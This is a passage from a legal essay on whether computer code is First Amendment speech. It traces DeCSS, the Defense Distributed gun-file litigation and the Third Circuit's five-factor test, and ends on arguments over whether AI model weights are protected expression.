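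The objection became stronger in 2015, when *Reed* ended Newman's rule that the government's purpose is controlling. The town in that case had limited signs directing people to church services more tightly than political signs. The Court added that defining speech by its "function or purpose" is a subtler way for a law to sort it by message. Taken literally, this would be a serious problem for *Corley*, which rests entirely on function.

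The Court narrowed the phrase in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022). Austin treated signs advertising something on the same premises more favourably than signs advertising things elsewhere, so an inspector had to read a sign to know which rule applied. The Court still found the ordinance content-neutral, because the sign's message mattered only for determining where the advertised thing was. It said a law may consider function or purpose without being content-based, unless it uses them as a substitute for subject matter.

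*Reed* and *Corley* also use the word "function" differently. A campaign sign's function is to persuade voters, which it can do only if they read it, whereas DeCSS decrypts a film whether or not anyone has read the program. The DMCA's text also supports Newman, since it covers any "technology, product, service, device" and does not mention code. Prosecutors have used it against people who sold counterfeit satellite television cards and microchips that defeat the locks on game consoles.

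The comparison with Austin's signs is imperfect. A sign's location is separate from its message about the product, whereas a programmer who reads DeCSS learns how to do the same thing it makes a computer do. The Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) helps the challengers on this point. Some of the plaintiffs wanted to train a Kurdish group in using international law to settle disputes peacefully, despite a ban on giving terrorist groups material support. The Court upheld the ban, but held that intermediate scrutiny was not enough because the plaintiffs would break the law by communicating a message. Corley also broke the law by publishing something, but he would have broken it just as surely by posting a version of DeCSS that no human could read, so it is hard to describe the law as punishing him for a message.

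That answer works because decrypting a film does not itself communicate anything. A ban on software capable of printing leaflets against the mayor would be a ban on the leaflets, even if its drafters called it a rule about function. Much of what a language model does is produce text, so a law triggered by a model's capabilities could face this problem even though the DMCA does not.

### *Green* and the same statute after *Reed*

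The D.C. Circuit considered these arguments in *Green v. United States Department of Justice* (2022). Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, wanted to publish a book on security research that included examples of code for bypassing digital locks. Andrew Huang, an inventor, wanted to sell a device called NeTVCR that removes the copy protection from digital video, and to publish its code so that others could improve it. They sued before anyone had prosecuted them.

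Judge Pillard (2024) recounts in *Matthew Green v. DOJ* that the trial court refused in 2019 to dismiss Green and Huang's claims about their own projects, because the government had not yet shown that the DMCA avoided restricting substantially more of their speech than necessary. The court applied intermediate scrutiny, so that test is not always a formality. But in 2021 the court declined to block enforcement while the case continued, and Green and Huang appealed.

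Green's appeal failed because the government said he was free to publish his book. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the book would be legal even if a reader could piece together a circumvention tool from the code in it, and he said yes. The trial court had reached a similar conclusion, reasoning that Green would design and market the book for teaching. The government's concession is some evidence that the DMCA does not ban circumvention as a subject, since Green could write about breaking digital locks and print the code.

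The government did not dispute that the First Amendment covered Huang's claim. Its lawyer agreed that code is expressive "if you write code so somebody can read it". The court therefore did not need to decide whether the First Amendment covers code, though it noted that the other circuits to consider the question had agreed that it can.

Judge David Tatel then held that the law was content-neutral, quoting *Corley* and calling *City of Austin* "virtually dispositive". He reasoned that officials may have to read code to learn what it does, but that under the DMCA its message matters only insofar as it shows what the code does. He thought the case easier than *City of Austin* because the city had been regulating signs as speech. The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, summarized the ruling in a headline as letting the government regulate code because of what it does, even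 if not because of what it says.

Tatel wrote that the law "easily" survived intermediate scrutiny. The Copyright Office had found that NeTVCR would let people record almost anything a modern television can display and put it online. Huang had spent most of his brief arguing for strict scrutiny and did not meaningfully answer this evidence. The ruling is therefore a better guide to content neutrality than to how well a law must be tailored, and the court was only predicting who would win.

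Green and Huang later dropped the claims about their own projects and asked the courts to strike down the provisions as a whole. The D.C. Circuit (2024) refused, writing that the statute "expressly regulates conduct" and that selling circumvention tools is no more expressive than selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. The court came close to saying that the First Amendment does not cover distributing such tools at all, which the government had not argued two years earlier. But it was answering a claim that the law restricted too much speech overall, and such claims rarely succeed against laws aimed mainly at conduct. When it considered particular examples, such as a teacher who wants to copy a film clip for a lesson, it still used intermediate scrutiny.

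### The Supreme Court's 2025 decisions

The Supreme Court has not ruled on a law that restricts code for its function, but two decisions from 2025 are relevant to *Corley*'s reasoning. In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Court upheld a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. They treated the law as content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting data on the app's 170 million American users. The government had also warned that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, which is much closer to a concern about content. But the Court found that Congress would have passed the law to prevent the data collection alone.

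The decision supports the view that a law can restrict a great deal of speech and still be content-neutral if the government's reason for it is unrelated to what anyone says. It is less helpful to a legislature that wants to ban publication, because a new owner could have shown the same videos on TikTok, whereas the order against Corley removed the code itself from his site. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow.

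*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* concerned a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The law identifies websites by their content, and three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It reasoned that a state may keep this material from minors and that adults have no right to avoid an age check. Any burden on adults was therefore, in its view, incidental to regulating activity that the First Amendment does not protect.

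Newman had reasoned similarly, treating the restriction on what people could learn from DeCSS as incidental to a ban on what it could do. But the *Paxton* majority relied on a long history of keeping sexual material from children, and decryption programs have no comparable history of restriction. Adults in Texas can also see the material once they prove their age, while nobody could get DeCSS from Corley. *Paxton* therefore more strongly supports a rule about who may download a program than a ban on posting it.

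*Corley*'s conclusion on content neutrality still looks reasonably sound after the decisions since 2001, though a court would now have to start with the statute's words instead of its purpose. Newman's treatment of the evidence looks more vulnerable, because he expected Corley to show that a less restrictive technology was available. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which struck down a Massachusetts law keeping people away from the entrances to abortion clinics, the Supreme Court held that the government must show that measures burdening substantially less speech would fail. A publisher challenging a ban like the one in *Corley* today could demand that evidence from the government, even under intermediate scrutiny.

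## The view that code must be shown to be expressive: the gun-file cases

In the DVD case, the Second Circuit accepted that Eric Corley's program was speech, then weighed the government's reasons for banning it and ruled against him. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns, challenged a New Jersey law restricting their distribution. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against the company without weighing the state's reasons for its law. The court held that anyone who invokes the First Amendment for computer code must show that the use at issue is expressive, and that the company's complaint had not done so. By then the company had been fighting governments over its files for almost thirteen years, and no appeals court had decided whether they were speech.

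### The Liberator files and the State Department

Between late 2012 and early 2013, Defense Distributed posted free files for several gun parts and for the Liberator, a largely plastic, single-shot pistol with no serial number. People downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times. The company later prepared files for milling a metal lower receiver for the AR-15 rifle. This part holds the others together and is the only one that federal law treats as a firearm, so it normally carries the serial number. Federal law allowed people to make an unmarked lower receiver for their own use. Making one ordinarily took machining skill, but with the company's files, a computer-controlled mill could do most of the machining.

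A common format for 3D printing, STL, describes an object's surface as a mesh of small triangles. The file records the position of every corner, such as 10 millimetres across, 4 back and 25 up. Another program slices the shape into thin layers and works out the path the printer's nozzle must follow to build each one. Like a file of model weights, an STL file consists mostly of numbers and does nothing until other software reads them. But a person can open an STL file in a viewer and see a recognisable object, which isn't possible with model weights.

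On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down while officials reviewed them. The department was applying the arms-export rules that had governed encryption until 1996. It read them to mean that anyone who posted a controlled file where foreigners could download it was exporting it and needed approval first. The company complied and asked which files the rules covered. The rules gave the department 45 days to answer, but it took nearly two years. It found that the rules covered only some of the files, as the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight* (2019) recounts. Copies of the files stayed on the Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, throughout.

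### The Fifth Circuit leaves the speech question open

The company sued together with the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files. They argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint and asked for a preliminary injunction so the company could publish during the case. The trial court refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit upheld the refusal by two votes to one.

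In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), Judge Eugene Davis reasoned that wrongly refusing the injunction would stop the company from publishing only until it won at trial, while wrongly granting it would do permanent harm. The company would post new files in the meantime, foreign websites would copy them, and no later judgment could bring them back. When the company pointed out that the Liberator files were already on the Pirate Bay, Davis answered that it planned to release many more, including the milling files for the AR-15 receiver. He expressly took no position on whether the files were speech, what level of scrutiny applied, or whether posting a file online was an export.

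The same reasoning would apply to a developer that wanted to release model weights while it challenged a ban, because it could not recall the weights if it later lost. But the reasoning would also apply to publishing secrets, which cannot be recalled either, and in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 the Supreme Court still refused to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War.

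Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought Davis could not weigh the harms properly without asking who was likely to win, and she accused the majority of "a rote incantation of national security". In her view, posting a file on an American website was not an export. She considered the restriction content-based and thought the licensing scheme had the same kinds of defect that Judge Fletcher had found in *Bernstein*. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it "otherwise advisable", their 60-day deadline had many exceptions, and no court could review a refusal. By her account, in nearly forty years the department had never enforced the rules against someone for posting files on the internet.

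The Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2017 because only five judges voted to do so, according to Josh Blackman, a law professor who also represents the company (*5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed*, 2017). The Supreme Court then declined to take the case.

### The settlement and the Commerce rule

The State Department settled in 2018, before trial, and agreed to remove the files from the Munitions List, which covers items that need the department's approval for export. Washington and other states sued in Seattle. Judge Robert Lasnik first blocked the change, then set it aside in November 2019 on administrative-law grounds.

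In January 2020 the government tried again with formal rules, described in Thompson Hine's *Transfer of 3D Printed Gun Technology and Software to the EAR* (2021). The rules moved control of the files from the State Department to the Commerce Department, as President Clinton had done with encryption in 1996. Commerce does not usually control material that anyone can find online, but it made an exception for files that a printer or milling machine can use directly to make a firearm, frame or receiver. Posting those files online requires a licence. A design that someone must first convert into machine instructions may fall outside the rule. Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that the move "would effectively deregulate" the files, a phrase quoted in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key to Preventing the Proliferation*, by the gun-control group Everytown.

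In March 2020 another Seattle judge, Richard Jones, ordered the State Department to keep its existing controls on files for printing guns. A divided Ninth Circuit panel reversed him in April 2021 in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021). Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's additions to the Munitions List, and the panel held that the bar also covered removals. According to a case summary by Midpage, Congress had also exempted the Commerce Department's export functions from the ordinary law on challenging agency decisions. The injunction ended on 26 May 2021, according to a State Department notice in the Federal Register (2021).

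The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore concerns who may question an export classification, not speech. The Second Amendment Foundation complained that the states had left it and Defense Distributed out of the suit to avoid a First Amendment case. A publisher with a constitutional claim is in a different position from the states. Judges ruled on the First Amendment claims that Karn and Bernstein brought against the same kind of export control.

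### New Jersey's statute

Export controls don't keep Americans from downloading gun files within the United States. In July 2018, soon after the federal settlement, New Jersey's attorney general tried to prevent such downloads in his state. He told Defense Distributed to stop publishing printable-gun files for use by New Jersey residents, arguing that this was negligent and a public nuisance. The company took the files off its website and sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards instead. That November the state legislature passed a criminal law.

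The law forbids distributing certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not registered or licensed as a gun manufacturer. It covers "computer-aided design files or other code or instructions" in the form of an electronic model, if they "may be used" to make a 3D printer produce a gun, receiver, magazine or component. Distributing includes publishing, displaying, sharing or advertising a file, even for free. A separate provision makes it a crime for an unlicensed person to print a gun. In 2022 the state raised the offence from a third-degree to a second-degree crime, as Josh C notes in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

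Read literally, the law would let someone mail a New Jersey resident a book of printed measurements for the Liberator, because a book is not a digital model. The export rules had likewise allowed Karn to send encryption code abroad on paper. If a court applies intermediate scrutiny, New Jersey will have to explain why the difference between print and digital files matters. It could answer that very few people would copy a model's thousands of triangles from a book by hand.

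Defense Distributed says the state wrote the law to target the company. According to its petition, the attorney general named Cody Wilson, the company's director, at the signing ceremony and warned that "we will come after you". The company put its files back online in 2020 but now screens visitors and turns away anyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey who lacks a federal firearms licence.

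The company's lawsuit began in Texas and, after the Fifth and Third Circuits disagreed over venue, went to Judge Michael Shipp in New Jersey, who dismissed it in September 2023. Shipp distinguished expressive code from functional code and found too little in the complaint to tell which kind these files were. He told the plaintiffs what to add and let them amend the complaint, but they appealed without changing it.

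### Coverage depends on how people use the code

Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous Third Circuit panel, first rejected two claims that did not depend on the First Amendment. The plaintiffs could not sue under the Second Amendment because they had not alleged that anyone had tried to print a gun and could not. They also argued that nobody can know what "may be used" to program a printer, since one programmer can use a file that is worthless to another. Krause replied that the law depends on whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, which a jury can decide even if some cases are hard. That reply will help any legislature that wants to define restricted files by what they can do.

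On speech, she agreed with the other circuits that the First Amendment can cover code. But she held that a court may not assume coverage, "because code is inherently functional". Building a working car engine is not in itself an act of expression, and she thought one could say the same of code that merely makes a machine run. A publisher must therefore show that the burdened use of the code communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover what she called "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

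The plaintiffs had cited *Bernstein*, *Junger* and *Corley* to argue that code is speech. Krause found the three decisions less uniform than the plaintiffs suggested. She noted that the *Bernstein* panel had called encryption source code expressive "as employed by those in the field of cryptography", and had a record showing that cryptographers used code to state hypotheses and check one another's work. *Junger* was broader, and she thought the Sixth Circuit had ignored how people actually used source code and relied on the "mere possibility" that they might use it expressively. In *Corley*, she emphasised the different audiences for code and the Second Circuit's statement that the First Amendment never protects commands to a computer.

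Her reading of *Bernstein* is persuasive, since Judge Fletcher stressed the cryptographers' evidence and said that much software is surely not expressive. *Corley* is weaker support for her view. By her own account, the Second Circuit treated code sent from one programmer to another as speech because a person can understand it. This test depends on what the code can communicate, which is close to the test of possible expression she criticised in *Junger*.

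### The musical score and the bank robbery

Krause accepted that the Sixth Circuit's comparison between source code and a musical score "has intuitive appeal", but rejected it because a score has no purely functional use. Playing and composing music are always expressive, and writing a score does not by itself cause an inexpressive task to happen, whereas code can.

She then borrowed two examples from Orin Kerr, the legal scholar who had criticised *Junger* and whom Judge Newman had answered in *Corley*. Robbing a bank is an effective way to teach someone how to rob one, and kicking people in the shins shows them clearly what a kick in the shins is. Neither act is speech, so the ability to communicate cannot be enough to make something speech.

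The point about music is good, but it depends on what the machine produces. A player-piano roll works the instrument without anyone reading it, yet few people would call the roll purely functional, because the result is music. A printer working from the Liberator file, by contrast, produces a pistol. Kerr's examples are less convincing when applied to publication, because a robber who teaches by robbing has already robbed the bank, while a company that publishes a gun file has not yet made a gun. A written plan for a robbery is a closer comparison, and judges treat written plans as speech even when they uphold a punishment for supplying one.

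Krause also warned that if all code were speech, laws against distributing viruses and ransomware would be in doubt. But nobody in the case needed to defend that result. Under *Junger* and *Corley*, a court would treat such a law as a burden on speech and require the government to give its reasons, but would very probably uphold it, as the Second Circuit upheld the ban on DeCSS.

The plaintiffs also argued that the files are information and that all information is speech. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Vermont law against selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing. The Court had remarked that creating and disseminating information is speech. Krause treated the remark as a side comment, since the Court had decided the case on the assumption that the records might be a mere commodity. The Court struck down the law because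 the state had wanted to silence drug companies' sales pitches. She also discussed *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded call between union negotiators. In her reading, that case depended on the purpose of passing on the recording, which was to tell people what the negotiators had said. She thought gun files were more like aeronautical charts, which other judges had treated as products.

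Her treatment of *Sorrell* is defensible but narrow. The justices said there was "a strong argument" that the prescription records were speech, though they did not have to decide the question. Another circuit could give that sentence more weight.

### The five factors

To decide whether the First Amendment covers a particular use of code, the Third Circuit told judges to look at the facts and the context. It listed five considerations:

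1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it, including exactly how the writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through the code, and with whom. A programmer may be addressing a person, for instance, or a person may be giving a command to a machine.
4. The purpose for which the code operates, which may be to perform a function, to express an idea, or both.
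5. What the code communicates, if anything.

Suppose an engineering lecturer sends the Liberator file to a class, which opens it on screen to study how the designer got a plastic barrel to survive a shot. The lecturer is using the file to teach other people, and it conveys a design. Suppose instead that a buyer downloads the same file and sends it straight to a printer without looking at it. No person reads the file or learns anything from it. The first factor is the same in both cases, but nearly all the others differ.

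The lecturer and the buyer can both use a public website, and the court did not say whose use counts. It also did not rank the factors or say how much expression is enough. A publisher deciding whether to post a file would have to predict how strangers will use it and how a judge will later describe that use.

The test could still turn out to be lenient. Krause excluded code that is *purely* functional. If any genuine expressive use is enough, most people who publish code for others to read can pass by describing one. If a judge may instead weigh expression against function and find the expression too slight, the same five factors could exclude a great deal of code. Language in the opinion supports either reading, and the court did not need to choose because it found no expression to weigh.

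Commentators have described the ruling in very different ways. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of First Amendment protection for their code. Everytown Law, which had filed a brief for New Jersey, headlined its article *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026). That headline goes well beyond the decision. The judges did not decide whether the law was constitutional under the First Amendment, because the plaintiffs had not said enough to make them consider the question.

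### Why the complaint failed

General conclusions don't count on a motion to dismiss, and Krause found two gaps in what the complaint alleged as fact.

The plaintiffs had not explained which of their files the New Jersey law restricted. They grouped all of them as "digital firearms information", which included design files in half a dozen formats as well as plain text files about the National Firearms Act. The state had not forbidden anyone to share those text files. The complaint also listed "files concerning" the Liberator without describing their contents. As far as the judges could tell, some of these might be histories of the pistol, and the law does not restrict histories.

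The plaintiffs had also not explained what was expressive about the files the law does restrict. The complaint called the files "an important expression of technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter" and said that all of them had these values "in the abstract". Krause disregarded this as a bare conclusion. She said that design files may not fit the distinction between source code and object code, and that different formats might raise different issues. But she declined to examine any of the formats because the complaint did not explain how they worked.

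The plaintiffs may have found it awkward to show both that the law applied to a file and that the file was speech. For the first, they had to say that the file could program a printer to make a gun, while their case for the second rested partly on the claim that the files are "mere information stores" that do not run by themselves. These claims are compatible, and Bernstein had shown how to combine them by admitting that Snuffle encrypted messages and filing statements from cryptographers about what they learned from reading such code. Defense Distributed could have identified one STL file, said that a printer can produce a receiver from it, and described how engineers open it to measure and modify the part.

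Wilson rejected the court's account, telling Courthouse News "We described what they did" and calling the ruling "a purposeful evasion of the question". In *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), his allies at the Second Amendment Foundation similarly objected to technicalities. They have a point about the design files. According to Defense Distributed, the complaint said that people use the files for study and visualisation, and that making a gun from one takes additional software and human judgement. A more generous panel might have found that sufficient at such an early stage. But Shipp had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add detail about files they had made themselves, and it is hard to see what they gained by refusing, except perhaps a simpler appeal on the claim that all code is speech.

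### The petition to the Supreme Court

The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The plaintiffs petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. Besides the question about venue, they ask whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code" automatically or only when there are further signs that the code is expressive.

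Defense Distributed argues that the Third Circuit should have considered what the code does only when it weighed the government's reasons for the law. It compares code to threats and incitement. A threat frightens its victim and incitement can start a riot, but judges still treat the words as speech. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court held that the state must prove a mental state of at least recklessness before it may punish a speaker for a threat.

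The comparison supports the order the company wants, but threats and incitement do their harm through people understanding them, whereas a printer makes a gun without understanding anything. The company accepts a version of this distinction. It agrees with the *Vartuli* ruling that software designed to bypass the user's mind can fall outside the First Amendment, and says what matters is whether the code communicates with human beings.

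That concession makes the company's rule harder to distinguish from the Third Circuit's. In the trial court, the plaintiffs argued that all code is protected expression, but their question to the Supreme Court is about *communicative* code, so a judge has to determine whether a given file communicates. That means asking who reads the file and what they learn from it, which are two of the Third Circuit's five factors. For source code, a judge could look to *Junger*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that source code as a class is a means of exchanging ideas. No appeals court has made a similar finding about STL files or model weights.

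There is still disagreement about who must show that code is expressive, and when. The company says that publishers of unfamiliar technology will need something like expert evidence just to survive a motion to dismiss. It notes that the Supreme Court extended the First Amendment to films, the internet and video games without demanding such proof. That objection is fair when a plaintiff knows little about the code, as a would-be recipient might, but weaker when a company is describing its own products. Krause also did not exclude any medium from protection, as a court would by holding that video games can never be speech.

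### How deep the split with *Junger* goes

The company tells the justices that the Third Circuit "expressly rejects" the Sixth Circuit's rule, and that the Second and D.C. Circuits agree with the Sixth. The petition's chances depend partly on whether the circuits actually disagree.

The rule does conflict with *Junger*. Junger won First Amendment coverage for source code without having to show how anyone used his particular programs, while a publisher in the Third Circuit now has to make that showing. Other circuits support the company less than it suggests. *Corley* helps it, but in *Green* the government had conceded that the First Amendment covered the claim, so the D.C. Circuit's remark about agreement among the circuits did not decide the question.

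The older cases would probably have had the same results under the Third Circuit's test. Junger was writing for students, Bernstein for fellow researchers and Corley partly for programmers, so each could have described a human audience and a reason for addressing it. The two approaches would produce different results mainly for someone who publishes code but cannot or will not say what people learn from it.

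This makes the gun-file case an awkward one for settling the question. Defense Distributed correctly says that more technical detail could not have removed the conflict between the circuits. But more detail might have won it the argument on coverage in the Third Circuit, and the justices may prefer a case in which the lower courts know what the files are. Other cases may present the question soon, since a federal court in Florida has already adopted the five factors in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*.

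The docket in the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that the justices had been due to discuss the petition at their private conference on 9 October 2026. The Court then asked New Jersey for a response, and the state obtained an extra month to write it. The petition was still pending on 2 December, a week after the state filed its opposition. Four of the nine justices must vote to accept a case for the Court to hear it.

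If the Court takes the case and rules for the company on First Amendment coverage, New Jersey's law will still be in force. The lower courts will have to decide whether the law is content-based, whether it is a prior restraint and whether the state can justify it, none of which the Third Circuit reached. New Jersey will have to defend a rule that lets licensed manufacturers have the files and keeps them from nearly everyone else. It will not have the national security interest that persuaded the Fifth Circuit, but it could point to untraceable guns in the hands of people who would fail a background check.

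## The case that model weights are speech

Under the Third Circuit's test, a developer who wanted to publish model weights would have to show what they express. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (July 2024), the lawyer Michel Paradis argued that the weights of large language models, which learn from text and produce it, encode speech chosen by the developer. He concluded that a law restricting those weights should face strict scrutiny. Other writers base their argument on what people do with weights: researchers exchange findings through them, users run them, and some people might publish them in protest.

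### Data and instructions

Paradis divides an AI system into inputs, algorithms, model weights and outputs. People debating whether "code" is speech usually treat the algorithms and the weights as one thing, which he thinks is a mistake. An algorithm is a set of instructions for the computer, and the weights are the data it works on. In microgpt, for example, Karpathy's Python is the algorithm and the trained numbers are the data.

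Paradis accepts most of what the Second Circuit said in *Corley*. He agrees that courts treat publishing instructions as expressive conduct and apply the intermediate test from *O'Brien*. But he argues that a language model's weights, unlike instructions, represent a body of human writing and are therefore "pure speech", like the writing itself.

A judge may not care much that programmers separate data, such as model weights, from instructions. Changing a weight changes what the machine does, just as changing a line of the program can. The gun files are also mostly data, and New Jersey restricts them because of what a printer can make from them.

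### Editorial judgment and *Moody*

Paradis relies heavily on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court decided earlier the same month. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. A majority of the justices explained that a platform, like a newspaper, exercises editorial judgment when it decides what to show. Presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is itself expressive, even if algorithms do the sorting.

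Paradis argues that developers make similar choices when they select a model's training text and decide how much weight to give each part. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. Copyright law also protects a compiler's selection and arrangement, even when nobody can own the individual items.

Developers make further choices after a model's initial training on text. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a published constitution that sets out how they should behave. An August 2026 article in Lawfare describes such a document as both a statement of the company's values and a way of controlling the model, and predicts that regulators will try to change it.

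The editorial argument is most convincing against a law that controls which views models express. Paradis points to China, where officials audit training data and test models' answers to make sure they express approved ideas. If Congress did the same, it would be dictating opinions, as Florida and Texas tried to do with social media feeds.

A ban on releasing weights is a harder case. If Congress forbade anyone to publish a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer might have to leave some virology papers out of the training data, but could otherwise choose any sources and promote any opinions.

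Some judges may also doubt that training involves enough human choice. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Paradis answers that a machine does the learning but people direct what it learns. Barthold (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, adds in *AI + 1A* that the Supreme Court protected the organisers of a Boston parade in 1995 even though they let nearly every group march and did not edit the groups' messages. On that reasoning, developers need not choose each weight to be responsible for the result.

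*Moody* supports strict scrutiny less strongly than Paradis's conclusion requires. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts had not properly examined the laws' full range of applications. As Barthold acknowledges, the passage on editorial judgment was not strictly necessary to that result, although the majority wrote it to guide the lower courts. Paradis accepts that the justices left open whether strict scrutiny applies to laws about algorithmic moderation.

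Even pure speech does not always receive strict scrutiny. Paradis compares a limit on a model's size to a law regulating the resolution of an image or the tone of a piece of music. But in *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court treated music as protected expression and still upheld New York City's control of the volume at a Central Park bandshell. It applied only intermediate scrutiny because the city's aim was unrelated to what the musicians were saying. A size limit that applied to every model alike would resemble that rule, so a judge could agree that weights are speech and still apply intermediate scrutiny.

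### Photographs, recordings and unreadable numbers

Paradis was answering Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Alan Rozenshtein, who argued in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights generally express nothing, partly because nobody can read them.

Paradis replies that most electronic speech is also unreadable until a machine decodes it. A compressed photograph is a file of numbers describing patterns of light and colour, which a viewer program combines into a picture. A music CD stores a song as microscopic marks. A government could not defend a ban on either by arguing that people cannot read the numbers or marks. Paradis also notes that the First Amendment covers instrumental music, which has no literal meaning, so speech does not have to contain a definite statement.

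These examples are a good answer to the objection that a person must be able to read a file directly for it to count as speech, but they describe weights less well. Everyone who opens the photograph file gets the same photograph, while running a model does not normally reproduce its training text. Microgpt has far fewer weights than there were names in its training list, so the weights cannot hold the whole list. They record spelling patterns, which the program can use to produce names that were not on the list.

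Paradis accepts that language models condense their sources much more than a compressed photograph does, and that they generally do not convey a distinct idea the way a sentence does. But he argues that protection does not depend on either point under existing First Amendment law.

Model weights may be closer to a table of statistics than to a photograph. If a linguist counted how often each word follows another in a century of newspapers and published the results, few people would doubt that the table was speech, even though it reproduced no article. The Supreme Court's remarks in *Sorrell* about creating and disseminating information would support that view. But people read such a table to learn about newspapers, whereas they download weights mainly to run a model.

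A language model's behavior when it runs may support Paradis's argument more than the origin of its weights does. If a legislature bans a release because it fears what people will read in the model's output, that ban is harder to call content-neutral than the ban on DeCSS. The argument is weaker if the legislature fears that the model will break into computers by itself, because that harm does not depend on anyone reading the output.

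The policy writer Dean Ball appealed to the same feature in June 2026, after the US government held back new models over security concerns. *The Once And Future Fable #5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ball asking which facts would best show a court that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. Ball wanted advocates to move beyond the slogan "code is speech", and thought it should count for "quite a bit" that the technology is a *language* model. He was looking for a good test case but did not expect an easy win, given the national security concerns.

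### Models trained on something other than language

Paradis limits his argument to language models. He assumes that the First Amendment protects models trained on moves in the board game Go or on protein folding to whatever extent it protects scientific data. A model trained on DNA sequences would therefore fall outside his main argument, although it might be among the models a legislature most wants to control.

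The distinction is not clear-cut even for language models. Developers now also train them by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems, adjusting the weights towards answers that pass an automatic check. Skills learned this way depend less on a collection of other people's speech. A developer could still argue that choosing the problems was an editorial decision, but that choice expresses little of a point of view, much like a teacher's choice of arithmetic exercises.

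### Researchers who share weights

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, argued in comments to the Commerce Department in March 2024 that the reasoning of *Bernstein* and *Junger* would apply if the government were trying to stop the expression of scientific knowledge, "whether about AI or generated by AI" (CDT, 2024). But it accepted that weights are not code and that people cannot understand them directly, which it said might prove to be an important difference from the encryption cases.

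If a research team reports that an hour of fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, publishing the altered weights lets other researchers test the claim, look for the cause and try to repair the damage. Fletcher described cryptographers similarly publishing source code so that colleagues could try to break it.

For this work, a hosted service is often a poor substitute for the weights, because its users cannot examine or change them. According to CDT, businesses that build on such services complain that frequent model changes make it hard to keep their own products stable. CDT also says some providers have blocked research that could reveal harms.

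This argument does not depend on language, so it covers a protein model as well as a chatbot. It is also the most likely to meet the Third Circuit's test, because a researcher can say who is communicating with whom and what they learn. But it may not justify a public release, since the government could reply that researchers can exchange findings by sharing the weights only with vetted colleagues. Someone would then have to decide who counts as a researcher. If officials did so without clear criteria, they would have the kind of discretion that troubled the *Bernstein* panel.

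### Rights in a model's outputs

Much of the 2026 debate concerns model outputs, and an argument that protects a chatbot's answers does not automatically protect the weights used to generate them. Barthold writes almost entirely about outputs. He argues that people have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that developers exercise editorial control over what their models produce. He would therefore treat an order forbidding chatbots to discuss a subject as censorship, even if no human had written the answers.

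The courts have also not settled whether a language model's output is speech. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that it is, and the case settled (Lyons, 2026, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*). Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, support emphasizing listeners' rights in outputs but regard distributing weights as conduct rather than speech.

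### Whether users need the weights

One argument for protecting weights is that people can't receive a model's answers if the law stops them from running it. Rozenshtein, a leading opponent of treating weights as speech, accepts part of this argument in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). He compares weights to a video game's object code, which he thinks is not protected speech, even though the government could not ban the sale of the game. A restriction on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He adds that most users reach models through the cloud and do not need the weights.

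That answer depends on the hosted service staying available, which proved less certain in June 2026 than it had seemed. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the federal suspension of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model soon after its launch. On 26 June the government let some organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use it again, but Anthropic was still waiting for permission to restore Fable 5, its model for the general public. If people had already downloaded the weights, the government could not have cut them off in this way. That would have protected users, but it is also why a government might want to prevent the release of weights.

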